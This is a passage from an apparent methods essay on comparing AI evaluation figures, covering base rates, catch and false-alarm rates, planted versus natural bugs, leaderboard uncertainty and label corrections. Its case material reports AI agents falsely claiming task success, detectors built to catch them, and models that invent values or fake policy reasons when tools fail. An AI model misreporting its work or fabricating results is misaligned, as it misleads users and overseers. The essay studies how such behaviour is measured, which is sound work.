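A fairer comparison puts both systems at a prevalence of 7%. The judge's precision and flag rate imply its false-alarm rate at each of the three thresholds:

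f = r × (1 − precision) / (1 − p)

With a prevalence of 44.6%, this gives false-alarm rates of 4.0%, 7.6% and 16.2%. At a prevalence of 7%, the same three thresholds would flag 4.1%, 8.0% and 16.9% of runs. Linear interpolation between the last two gives a catch rate of about 16% at a flag rate of 10%.

| Flag rate | Ceiling for the judge | Judge, as published | Judge, converted to 7% prevalence | Classifier's lead, published | Classifier's lead, converted |
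|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 6% | 8% | 8.5 times | 6.5 times |
| 10% | 22% | 13% | 16% | 5.5 times | 4.5 times |
| 20% | 45% | 25% | 28% | 3.5 times | 3 times |

The leads are rounded to the nearest half. The last converted catch rate lies just beyond the judge's published points, so it comes from a straight line to the end of the ROC curve. All the converted values assume that the judge would flag the same share of each class in the larger set.

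The classifier still wins easily, so Advani's conclusion holds. But its lead is smaller than published, and it is uncertain because the judge flagged only about 20 runs, 10% of about 200.

The correction to the judge's precision is much larger. At a 10% flag rate, converting to 7% prevalence lowers it from 58% to about 11%, compared with 50% for the classifier. The published table shows the judge as more precise than the classifier at flag rates of 10% and 20%, but those figures aren't comparable, because flagging runs at random would give a precision of about 45% on the judge's test set and only 7% on the classifier's.

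### When failures are rare

The judge's precision collapses because false alarms come from the large class of good runs. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that looks for break-ins to computer systems. In the article's main example, which Beznosov (2012), in *Intrusion Detection*, reproduces in a set of lecture slides, a system produces a million log records a day, of which 20 belong to intrusions. By Bayes' rule,

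precision = p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

When the prevalence of intrusions is 20 in a million, a detector that catches all of them with a false-alarm rate of 0.001% has a precision of 66%. Lowering the catch rate to 70% reduces the precision only to 58%, but raising the false-alarm rate to 0.1% reduces it to about 2%, even if the detector still catches every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detector's performance.

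False successes are not that rare in Advani's data, but their prevalence varies enough between domains to have a similar effect. At a 10% flag rate, the classifier's catch rate of 72% and precision of 50% imply a false-alarm rate of 5.4%. Suppose it had exactly these catch and false-alarm rates in every domain:

| Domain | False successes | True successes | Prevalence | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
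|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline and retail | 601 | 4,538 | 11.7% | 433 | 245 | 64% |
| Telecom | 15 | 3,608 | 0.4% | 11 | 195 | 5% |

The last three columns are calculated, not taken from Advani. In telecom, reviewers would read about 206 runs to find 11 false successes, even though the classifier would work just as well there as elsewhere. For half of the flagged telecom runs to be false successes, the classifier's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5.4% to 0.3% at the same catch rate.

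Whether a false-alarm rate counts as low depends on how common failures are. Detector A's 50% catch rate and 1% false-alarm rate would give a precision of 79% on the full set of tau2-bench runs and 17% in telecom. A fixed false-alarm rate allows a fair comparison between detectors, but a team can't tell from it how many of its alarms will be worth reading.

### Operating points in code review

AI code review shows why a catch rate means little without a false-alarm rate. Mahmud, of the University of Florida, tested twelve models on 114 circuit designs written in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. In Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, each design has one module that passes a simulation test and one that fails it. A model saw the specification and one of the two modules, and had to decide whether the module was correct or buggy. The catch rates below are 100% minus the published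 miss rates, with buggy modules as the positive class:

| Model | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.1% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 58.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (with extended thinking) | 97.4% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.7% | 41.2% |

GPT-4.1 has a slightly higher catch rate than Claude Haiku 5.5, but it also rejects most of the correct modules. If one module in ten were buggy instead of one in two, about 16% of the modules GPT-4.1 rejected would be buggy, compared with 86% of those Haiku rejected.

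The table also shows why fixing an operating point can be hard in practice. Gemini 3.8 Flash catches more bugs than Haiku but also raises more false alarms, so neither is better at every threshold that might matter. Comparing them at the same false-alarm rate would require moving at least one model's threshold, but each model gives a verdict, not a ranking. The models also stated their confidence, but this doesn't always help. Gemma 4 31B, for example, reported full confidence on 224 of the 228 modules, which leaves almost no thresholds to choose from.

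Another approach is to fix the number of comments that a developer will read. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, did this with CRBugBench, a benchmark built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft. Its public part has 1,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase, and each contains a bug that developers later confirmed. The AI reviewer ranks its comments by severity, and the catch rate is the share of pull requests in which the known bug appears among the first *k* comments. These are the results for bugs that human reviewers found before the change was merged:

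| Model | First comment only | First three | First five | Average number of comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.3% | 71.2% | 79.6% | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 47.8% | 62.5% | 64.7% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.6% | 65.9% | 70.0% | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% | 61.9% | 65.6% | 2.7 |

Opus 5 leads Sonnet 5 by half a percentage point if developers read one comment and by 15 points if they read five. Sonnet 5 is ahead of Opus 4.8 with one comment and behind it with five. This is partly because Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 write fewer than three comments on average, so they seldom reach the limit of five. Developers therefore have more to review from some models than from others under that limit, whereas a fixed flag rate would make the review load equal.

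CRBugBench has no false-alarm rate, because every pull request contains a known bug and comments that don't match it may point to real bugs that nobody has recorded. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by also measuring the share of comments that language models judge useful. On 174 pull requests, the two best systems, based on GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, caught nearly the same share of known defects (33.7% and 33.0%), but the share of useful comments was 17 percentage points lower for the GPT-5-mini system. The commercial reviewer Gemini Code Assist caught 8.1% of the known defects, although 78.0% of its comments were useful.

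### Planted and natural errors

Researchers can plant errors in correct work or collect errors that arose naturally. Planting gives them a known number of positive cases, but the planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Mahmud tested this on 42 designs for which both kinds of bug were available. The natural bugs were mistakes that code-writing models had made, and the planted ones were small mutations, such as a swapped operator. Each of the twelve models reviewed both versions, for a total of 504 reviews of each kind:

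| | Natural bugs | Planted bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | 28 of 504 | 9 of 504 |
| Miss rate | 5.6% | 1.8% |
| Catch rate | 94.4% | 98.2% |
| False-alarm rate on the correct modules | 22% | 21% |

The models missed natural bugs three times as often as mutations, although the catch rates differ by less than 4 points. Mahmud suggests this is because a mutation changes one visible element, while a model's own mistake sits in code written to look right. Differences in task difficulty can't explain the result, because the designs and the correct modules are the same in both columns. Ten of the twelve models missed natural bugs more often. But Mahmud's significance test (p < 0.001) probably overstates the certainty, because it pools reviews of the same 42 designs, and one difficult bug can account for up to twelve misses.

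Natural errors need more careful labelling. Mahmud found that six of the original 120 "buggy" modules had no logic error and failed the test only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six accounted for 59 of the 118 apparent misses. Removing them raised the pooled catch rate from about 91.8% to 95.7%, a larger change than the difference in catch rate between planted and natural bugs.

Without matched designs, a comparison can greatly exaggerate the effect of planting. Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, tested models on 100 planted bugs and 50 real pull requests. They report results as F1, the harmonic mean of precision and catch rate. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real pull requests, a factor of 13. But the median code change was 5 lines long for the planted bugs and 117 lines for the real ones. The labels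 for the real bugs also came automatically from the lines that developers had changed, without human checking. The factor of 13 therefore combines the effects of size, labelling and the type of bug. (One of the authors works for VibeOps, a company with its own code-review product, and the study used that product's prompt.)

Planted errors can also make precision look too low. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a study of models that review each other's work, planted five errors in each of 30 documents and counted every other finding as a false positive. A reviewer therefore lost precision when it correctly pointed out an error from the original document.

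Catch rates also vary among natural errors. On CRBugBench, Claude Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before the merge, but only 64.2% of those found afterwards. At least one review had already missed the second group, so it is likely to contain harder bugs. Pereira and colleagues used a language model to remove defects that a reviewer could not infer from the code change, so their catch rates apply only to defects that the model classified as detectable.

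Advani's false successes are natural errors, except for a small planted set described in an appendix. To create that set, GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 honest failures so that they confidently claimed success. The classifier gave 10 of the 50 a probability of false success above 0.5. Advani presents this 20% as the share of cases in which the rewriting fooled the classifier, but by the stated criterion those are the runs it classified correctly. It therefore caught only 20% of the planted false successes, compared with 72% of the natural ones at a 10% flag rate. The thresholds may differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the planted errors seem to have been harder to catch here.

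## The case for comparing only systems tested together

Catch rates at a fixed false-alarm rate depend on which cases a study tests, even though they don't depend on prevalence. In Mahmud's code reviews, for example, the same models missed natural bugs three times as often as planted ones. According to the third position, matching definitions, denominators and thresholds is therefore not enough. A reader can rank two systems only if one study ran both on the same cases and labelled the results the same way. Otherwise, the cases could explain any difference between the figures.

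Shared cases also make a comparison more precise. Suppose that agents A and B each attempt the same 200 tasks once (the numbers are invented). Both succeed on 100 tasks, only A succeeds on 20, only B on 4, and neither on 76. A's success rate is 60% and B's is 52%. If only A solves *a* of the *n* tasks and only B solves *b*, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(a + b − (a − b)² / n) / n

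With both agents tested on the same tasks, the standard error of A's lead is 2.4 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 3 to 13 points. If the agents had achieved the same success rates on separate random samples of 200 tasks, the standard error would be 4.9 points and the interval would run from −2 to 18, which includes zero. Pairing helps because an unusually easy or hard task tends to affect both agents alike. Comparisons between two separate studies are usually even less reliable, because the studies also sample different kinds of tasks.

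### Easy and hard cases

Medical researchers have known about this problem for decades. In *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) reviewed a series of evaluations to find out why many diagnostic tests had proved worthless after initial optimism. They found two main problems. Some studies included too narrow a range of patients, so a test could seem excellent because it separated the clearly ill from the clearly healthy, yet perform poorly on patients in between. In other studies, the test reading and the true diagnosis weren't determined independently, which makes the two agree too often.

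*The Spectrum Effect in Tests for Risk Prediction, Screening, and Diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains how the mix of patients changes a test's accuracy. In its simulations, a person has a disease if an underlying quantity is above a threshold, such as a fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol/L for diabetes. The test measures that quantity with some error, so it mostly misclassifies people near the threshold. In a population with lower glucose overall, fewer people have diabetes, and those who do tend to be only just above the threshold. The test therefore misses more of them, and its sensitivity (catch rate) falls. Most healthy people are now far below the threshold, so specificity (100% minus the false-alarm rate) rises.

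Prevalence is only a rough guide to this effect. Usher-Smith and colleagues also simulated a population with two separate groups, one clearly healthy and one clearly ill. With prevalence at 20% in both simulations, sensitivity was 85% in the first and 98% in the second, and specificity was 95% and 99%. The difference came entirely from having fewer people close to the threshold in the second simulation.

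Real tests show similar variation. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points for each additional point of prevalence. Two studies whose prevalence differs by 40 points could therefore differ by roughly 4 to 20 points in specificity.

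They also cite an exercise test for coronary artery disease whose performance depended on the patients' blood pressure. Its positive likelihood ratio, which is the catch rate divided by the false-alarm rate, was 17.0 in patients with a systolic pressure of up to 140 mm Hg and 3.8 in those with higher pressure. If 10% of each group had the disease, a positive result would mean a 65% chance of disease in the lower-pressure group and a 30% chance in the higher-pressure group.

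### Why prevalence matters although the formulas omit it

A catch rate, like AUROC, is unaffected by prevalence only if the mix of cases within each class stays the same. Real populations that differ in prevalence usually differ in that mix too.

The mix can also change when agents improve. Suppose a detector catches 90% of obvious false successes and 30% of subtle ones, and a newer agent has stopped making most of the obvious errors. These numbers are invented:

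| In 1,000 success claims | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious false successes | 160 | 10 |
| Subtle false successes | 40 | 40 |
| Prevalence | 20% | 5% |
| False successes caught | 156 | 21 |
| Catch rate | 78% | 42% |

The detector catches each kind of error as often as before, but its overall catch rate falls by almost half. The same detector would therefore look much less reliable in a study of the newer agent than in a study of the older one.

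The medical argument can apply to AI runs even though diseases come in degrees and a run either passes its check or fails. Some failures can still be harder to detect than others. For example, a missing refund may be obvious from the tool records, while a wrong date may not be.

Case mix also limits what Bayes' rule can correct. In a hypothetical example from Usher-Smith and colleagues, a doctor reads two evaluations of a test for bacterial infection. The first compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and found that sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. The second tested the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of the doctor's patients with respiratory symptoms have a bacterial infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection using the first study's rates and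 50% using the second's. Both calculations use the correct prevalence, but the orthopaedic patients in the first study poorly represented people with a cough and no bacterial infection.

The example probably overstates the difference. The 92% specificity doesn't match the simulation it is supposed to come from, where specificity is 95% at a prevalence of 20% and rises as prevalence falls. With a specificity of at least 95%, the chance of infection would be at least 62%, not 50%.

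### One detector, several AUROC values

Advani's tau2-bench experiments show how much the choice of test cases can matter even within one paper. Advani trained three detectors to separate false successes from true ones and tested them in several ways, using the same labels throughout. The figures of 0.94 and 0.83 quoted earlier belong to the detector based on decision trees. All values in the table are AUROCs:

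| Test | Decision trees | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.940 | 0.913 | 0.933 |
| Unseen agent model | 0.913 | 0.904 | 0.895 |
| Unseen tasks | 0.825 | 0.849 | 0.827 |
| Unseen domain (airline or retail) | 0.665 | 0.696 | 0.660 |

Each row tests a different kind of generalisation:

- A random split trains on 70% of the runs and tests on another 15%. Several agents attempted each task, so the detector has usually seen other runs of the tasks on which it is tested. It can learn names and details that belong to tasks where false success is common.
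- The test on an unseen agent model leaves out all runs by one of the eight model families and tests on those. The tasks are still familiar.
- The test on unseen tasks keeps every run of a task on the same side of the split. Advani repeated it with five random splits and considers it the cleanest test of generalisation.
- The test on an unseen domain uses airline runs to test a detector that has never seen any, and likewise for retail.

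The decision-tree detector's score drops a little when the agent is new, more when the tasks are new, and most when the domain is new. In a new domain, its advantage over chance is 0.165, about three eighths of the 0.440 it had on the random split. A company that wants to monitor its own agent with a detector trained on another company's runs should expect a score closer to 0.67 than to 0.94.

There is no standard adjustment for converting a score on one kind of split into a score on another. On AppWorld, the same type of detector scored 0.972 on a random split, 0.953 on unseen tasks and 0.856 on unseen agent models. New models lowered the score more than new tasks did, which is the reverse of the result on tau2-bench. One reason may be that AppWorld has only four models, so leaving one out removes much of the variety in the training data.

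The mix of domains may also have raised the tau2-bench results. False successes are very rare in telecom, so a detector can do well just by recognising telecom runs. A rule could flag every airline and retail run and no telecom run, without checking whether any agent's claim is true. By Advani's counts, it would flag 601 of 616 false successes and 4,538 of 8,146 true ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.71.

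It is unclear how much this helped the trained detector. In the extreme case, the detector would rank every telecom run below every other run. If the test set had the same mix as the full data, an AUROC of 0.825 on all runs would then correspond to only about 0.71 on airline and retail runs. Most of the drop to 0.67 in an unseen domain would come from losing this shortcut rather than from a failure to generalise. The extreme case seems less likely because the detector had an AUROC of 0.834 on what appears to be the smaller, domain-balanced set of runs that Advani used to test the judges.

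That result is the fairest comparison between the detector and the judges, because both seem to have scored the same runs. The best judge had an AUROC of 0.64, so the detector's lead is large. Advani doesn't state whether the detector had seen any of these runs or tasks during training, so some doubt remains.

### Sixteen detectors on one protocol

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by testing all the systems themselves. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 16 hallucination detectors. It used 17 datasets, covering question answering, summarisation, mathematics, code and tool use, and four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered every question once, and all the detectors scored those same answers. Detectors that compare repeated answers also used the same five extra samples. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer as correct, hallucinated or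 an abstention, and the researchers left out the abstentions.

When detectors are tested together on one model and dataset, differences in prompts, answers or labels can't explain why one scored higher than another. Such tests can answer some questions that separate papers could not, such as whether detectors with access to a model's internal states are better than those that see only its output. For Llama-3.2-3B, detectors that use only text had an average AUROC of 0.661, those that use the model's word probabilities 0.665, and those that use internal states 0.659. But the internal-state detectors ranged from 0.57 to 0.75, so how a method uses the information matters more than how much access it has.

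The benchmark also shows that asking a model how confident it is works less well than checking whether its repeated answers agree. On the same Llama model, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.58, while three methods based on repeated answers had 0.68 to 0.69. The better methods need more compute because the model has to produce extra answers.

Some systems can have an advantage even when all are tested the same way. Li and colleagues split each dataset into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, so detectors that need training can learn from examples of the same dataset they are tested on. Methods that need no training, such as perplexity, gain nothing from this. Advani's detectors did much worse on unfamiliar material, so Li and colleagues' results are most useful to a team that has labelled examples of its own task. For a team without them, a simple untrained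 method might do better.

A shared protocol also can't correct labelling errors, which may favour some detectors over others, as word-overlap labels did. This is a particular concern for code, where running tests would often give more reliable labels.

Of the more than 500 AUROC values in the main results, over 30 lie between 0.50 and 0.52, but none is below 0.50. If many detectors were performing near chance, some should have fallen slightly below it. The benchmark may therefore reverse a detector's scores whenever its AUROC would be less than 0.5. If so, the weakest results are too favourable, because a user without labels wouldn't know which scores to reverse.

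### Leaderboards that mix target quantities

A higher rank on a public leaderboard can't by itself show that the underlying model is better, even though a leaderboard seems to test systems together by placing them on one benchmark. Each entry describes a complete configuration, including the model, its prompts, its tools and its budget. Huang examined whether the leaderboards' published records support the claim that one agent is better than another.

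Huang's method starts by stating the target quantity, including the mix of tasks and the source of the labels. It then estimates the gap between two agents on that target, calculates a 95% interval by resampling the tasks, and checks whether the gap is at least 2 percentage points. The method goes through the following conditions in order and gives each pair the first label that applies:

| Label | Condition |
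|---|---|
| Unsupported | The target includes a kind of task that one agent never attempted |
| Verifier-sensitive | Expert labels and automatic labels favour different agents |
| Underpowered | The interval includes zero, or the gap is under 2 points |
| Target-sensitive | The new mix of tasks reverses the published order or clearly changes the gap by more than 2 points |
| Stable | None of the above |

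Huang tested the method on simulated data, where the right label was known, and it chose that label in 96% to 100% of cases. An "underpowered" result doesn't necessarily mean that more data would help, because the true difference between two agents may be less than 2 points.

Huang compared the ten highest-ranked submissions on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues from 12 code repositories. The target gave each repository equal weight, regardless of how many issues it had. Of the 45 pairs, 39 were underpowered, one was target-sensitive and five were stable. These results used intervals that treat each pair as if it were the only comparison. When Huang widened the intervals to allow for making 45 comparisons at once, no pair remained distinguishable.

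Two submissions tied for the top raw success rate, 79.2%. One of them, which combined Live-SWE-agent with Claude 4.5 Opus, scored 76.8% when repositories counted equally. A submission by TRAE solved two fewer issues, for a raw rate of 78.8%, but its equal-weight score of 78.0% was the highest of all 134 submissions. The intervals around both equal-weight scores run from about 69% to 83% or more, so neither ranking of the two is well established.

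Part of this uncertainty comes from Huang's choice to weight repositories equally, which gives a few issues from a small repository as much influence as many issues from a large one. The 95% intervals around the adjusted scores are 14 to 15 points wide, compared with about 7 points for a simple success rate of 79% on 500 issues. Some pairs that Huang calls underpowered might therefore be distinguishable on the original mix, though that would support a narrower claim about the 500 issues as released.

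Agents on the same leaderboard may not have attempted the same tasks. In AgentRewardBench, the Llama agent had no runs on VisualWebArena, one of four groups of web tasks, so all four agents can be compared only on the other three groups. When Huang gave these three equal weight, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate fell from 33.9% to 30.0% and GPT-4o's from 32.8% to 27.6%. The order of the four agents didn't change, but Claude's lead over GPT-4o more than doubled, from 1.1 to 2.4 percentage points.

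The two automatic label sources for AgentRewardBench also err in opposite directions. The benchmark's rule-based checks missed 42% of the runs that experts considered successful, and understated the overall success rate by 8.6 points compared with expert labels. GPT-4o-mini overstated that rate by 7.9 points. A table that combines success rates from the two sources could therefore show a gap of more than 16 points between agents that experts would rate the same.

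On tau2-bench, the test settings mattered more than most differences between agents. One model, o4-mini, had telecom success rates ranging from 42.1% to 98.9% across four published settings. For the four systems tested on all three task types (airline, retail and telecom), pass@4 was 18 to 20 points higher than the success rate for a single attempt. None of the six pairwise comparisons among those systems had a clear winner.

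Cost can decide the ranking when success rates are this close. Huang scored each system by its success rate minus a penalty for each dollar a run cost. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first until the penalty reached 5.1 percentage points per dollar, when o4-mini overtook it.

On the Open Agent leaderboard, all 66 comparisons among the top 12 configurations were stable. But that leaderboard publishes only aggregate scores, so Huang could not calculate the task-level uncertainty that left most of the SWE-bench pairs undecided.

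### Rankings on another test

Even a clear winner on one test may lose on another, which is the main weakness of this position. In OpenHalDet, the best detector changes with the model whose answers it checks. These are the AUROC values, rounded, for four detectors on the RAGTruth dataset:

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
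| MIND | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| SAPLMA | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The first three detectors use a model's internal states. PRISM leads MIND by 15 points on Llama-3.1-8B but trails it by 19 on Qwen3-8B. SAPLMA comes first on only one of the four models but has the highest average, so it would be a sensible choice for a team that often changes models. The results come from a single random seed, so small gaps may be due to chance, but the large reversal between PRISM and MIND is unlikely to be.

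Studies that name the same dataset may still have tested different cases. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also used RAGTruth, and nearly all their methods performed close to chance, whereas MIND reached 0.84 in OpenHalDet. OpenHalDet used new answers labelled by GPT-4o-mini, while the original RAGTruth labels came from people. The studies also tested different detectors and models, so neither result disproves the other.

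Rankings can also depend on how much a user adapts a detector. On unseen tasks, Advani's three detectors finished in the reverse of their order on the random split, although the gaps were small enough to be chance. The difference became much larger when Advani added labelled examples from the new domain to the training data. With no examples, logistic regression scored 0.69 and decision trees 0.66. With 100 examples of each class, logistic regression improved to 0.83 while decision trees fell to 0.54. Advani's explanation is that the trees overfitted to the small set of new examples. (The added negative examples were apparently honest failures, not true successes, which may also have confused the trees.)

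Detectors tested in separate studies can be reliably compared through a shared baseline only if the gaps between systems stay the same even when their scores change. Otherwise, detector A could beat the baseline by 5 points in one study, and detector B could trail it by 5 points in another, without A being the better detector. The gap between semantic entropy and perplexity changed between *The Illusion of Progress* and OpenHalDet, although both tested the methods on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and used labels from GPT-4o-mini. In *The Illusion of Progress*, semantic entropy led by 4 points on the trivia dataset TriviaQA. In OpenHalDet, it trailed by 13 points on the average of eight question-answering datasets that include TriviaQA. A comparison that used either method as its baseline could therefore rank two detectors in the wrong order.

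## The case for converting results to a common quantity

Few agents or detectors appear in the same study, so a reader who compares only systems tested together can use almost none of the published figures. Those who take the fourth position consider this a waste of evidence. Studies with different denominators may still have counted the same event, and a reader can often use their counts to work out what one study would have reported under the other's rules. The answer may be a range instead of a single number, but a range can be enough for a practical decision. Someone who can tolerate false successes in at most 5% of runs can rule out an agent whose rate is somewhere above 10%. Conversion also makes assumptions visible, so readers can replace any they reject and recalculate.

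Four methods deal with differences in the denominator and the mix of cases, errors in the labels, and variation in results between studies of the same kind of detector.

### Changing the denominator

The simplest conversion uses the identity from the comparison of tau2-bench and AppWorld:

false successes / runs = (false successes / failures) × (failures / runs)

It requires no assumption, provided that both rates come from the same runs. A paper makes every conversion of this kind possible if it gives five counts:

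- false successes
- honest failures
- failures without a clear report
- successes that the agent claimed
- successes that the agent did not claim

Together they make up all the runs. For tau2-bench, Advani doesn't separate the last two.

If a study omits a count, a reader can still calculate how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures on tau2-bench and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview's, but Advani doesn't state how often each model failed. GPT-5.2 would have produced more false successes per run only if it had failed more than six times as often as the Qwen model (79 / 13). Such a gap seems unlikely between two recent frontier models, so the ranking is probably the same per run as per failure.

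### Changing the mix of cases

An overall rate is a weighted average of the rates for each type of case:

overall rate = sum over all types of (share of cases of that type × rate for that type)

If a study publishes the rate for each type of task, a reader can recalculate the overall rate using the mix of tasks in another study or in a real workload.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) provide a good case for this method. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash requests for exact values, such as the balance of a bank account, that only a tool could supply, and made the tool fail every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the responses. A response counted as dishonest if the model stated a value that the tool's reply didn't support, or declined to answer but invented a reason, such as a company policy. The main analysis covers 688 requests, 86 for each of eight types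 of failure. The tool reported an error in two of these types, and reported success but returned nothing usable in the other six.

These are the published rates of dishonest responses under two prompts. The deployment prompt included an instruction to base the answer on the value the tool returned, and the neutral prompt left that instruction out.

| What the tool returned | Neutral prompt | Deployment prompt |
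|---|---|---|
| The word "REDACTED" in place of the value | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| Unreadable characters | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| Outdated information | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| A response without the necessary field | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| No data | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| A server error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| A timeout error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| All eight types | 10.2% | 14.1% |

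The headline figure of 14.1% is the unweighted average of the eight rates in the last column. It therefore gives redacted values the same weight as timeouts and corresponds to a tool that signals a quarter of its failures. Sethi and colleagues state that their results don't reflect how failures are distributed in real systems. The next table uses the published rates to recalculate the average for other distributions, assuming that the six unsignalled types remain equally common.

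| Share of failures that the tool signals | Neutral prompt | Deployment prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.2% | 18.8% |
| 25% (as in the benchmark) | 10.2% | 14.1% |
| 50% | 7.2% | 9.4% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 1.9% |

If tools signalled 90% of their failures, the rate under the deployment prompt would be about 1.9%, less than a seventh of the published figure. The rate also depends on the types of failure in the remaining 10%. It would be 4.5% if all of them were redactions and 0.3% if all were cut-off responses.

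The ranking of the two prompts also reverses when tools signal more than about 83% of failures. This reversal is weak evidence about the prompts because it depends on only two dishonest responses among the 172 signalled failures under the neutral prompt. But it shows that an average over an artificial mix of signalled and unsignalled failures can't establish which prompt is safer in use.

Reweighting can also magnify sampling error. Under the deployment prompt, none of the 172 responses to signalled failures was dishonest, but the true rate could be as high as 1.7% (the upper 95% limit, treating responses as independent). In the benchmark's own mix, that uncertainty adds at most 0.4 percentage points to the overall rate. If 90% of failures were signalled, it could add as much as 1.6 points, raising the 1.9% estimate to about 3.4%.

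Sethi and colleagues count runs in which the model produced no text in their denominator, although such runs can't contain a fabrication. Advani left silent runs out of the AppWorld figure. Sethi and colleagues don't report how many runs were silent, so readers can't convert the 14.1% to a share of actual responses. Their denominator also consists entirely of failed tool calls. If 2% of an agent's calls failed and tools signalled nine tenths of those failures, dishonest responses would follow about 4 calls in 10,000.

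The paper's highest rate, 24.7% with the prompt from the agent framework CrewAI, can't be reweighted this way. It comes from a different procedure, in which the model responded once to a replayed exchange instead of calling the tool itself, and the paper doesn't break it down by failure type.

### Correcting for wrong labels

Changing the denominator or the mix doesn't help if the labels themselves are wrong. If a detector or judge supplied them, a reader can take the earlier formula for the flag rate, *r* = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*, and solve it for the prevalence *p*. (As before, *c* is the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate.) The result is the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

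p = (r − f) / (c − f)

At its middle threshold, the invented detector from the earlier examples has a catch rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It flags 28% of the first agent's success claims and 14% of the more capable agent's. The formula recovers the true shares of false claims, 30% and 6.7%. Someone who compared only the flag rates would conclude that the share of false claims had halved, when it had fallen by more than three quarters.

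In practice, *c* and *f* are estimates, and their errors carry over into the corrected figure. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a survey in East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given one false positive among 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the validation study.

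The formula can also return impossible values. If the invented detector flagged 8% of another agent's claims, the estimate would be −3.3%. Unless this happened by chance, the detector's error rates must have been different for that agent. As Edwards and colleagues explain, the correction is valid only if the error rates are the same in the new population as in the validation data.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the same correction to language models that grade answers as correct or incorrect. A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones overstates a model's accuracy if the true figure is below 75% and understates it if the true figure is above 75%, so raw scores understate the difference between weak and strong models. If such a judge accepts 30% of a model's answers, a 95% interval narrower than 10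 points requires about 200 human labels. Sometimes it is better to estimate accuracy from the human labels alone. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, none of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to have lower variance than one based only on human labels.

#### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, combines many machine labels with a few human ones and doesn't estimate catch or false-alarm rates at all:

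estimate = average machine label over all cases + average of (human label − machine label) over the checked cases

Suppose a judge marks 19% of 10,000 runs as false successes. People check 400 of these runs, chosen at random, and find 20 wrong flags and 8 misses. The judge overcounted by 12 in 400, or 3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 16%. Its standard error is 1.3 points, compared with 1.8 from the 400 human labels alone. If the judge had made twice as many errors in the checked runs, the standard error would also be 1.8, and using the judge would not make the estimate more precise.

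According to *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, prediction-powered inference is the same as the difference estimator that survey statisticians have long used. It needs a checked sample in which every case had a known chance of selection. The paper shows why, using samples of rated chatbot responses in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others. The bias didn't shrink as the samples grew, and the nominal 95% intervals covered the true value much less than 95% of the time. Prediction-powered inference can't correct this bias, because the judge's errors in such a sample differ from its errors overall. The same problem applies to runs that reach a human reviewer because a customer complained.

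The two corrections rest on different assumptions when a reader borrows them from another study. The judge in the example above has a catch rate of 87.5% and a false-alarm rate of 6%, so it would flag 10% of the runs of another agent whose true rate was 5%. Subtracting the borrowed 3 points would give 7%, while the Rogan–Gladen formula would give the correct 5%. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula for this reason.

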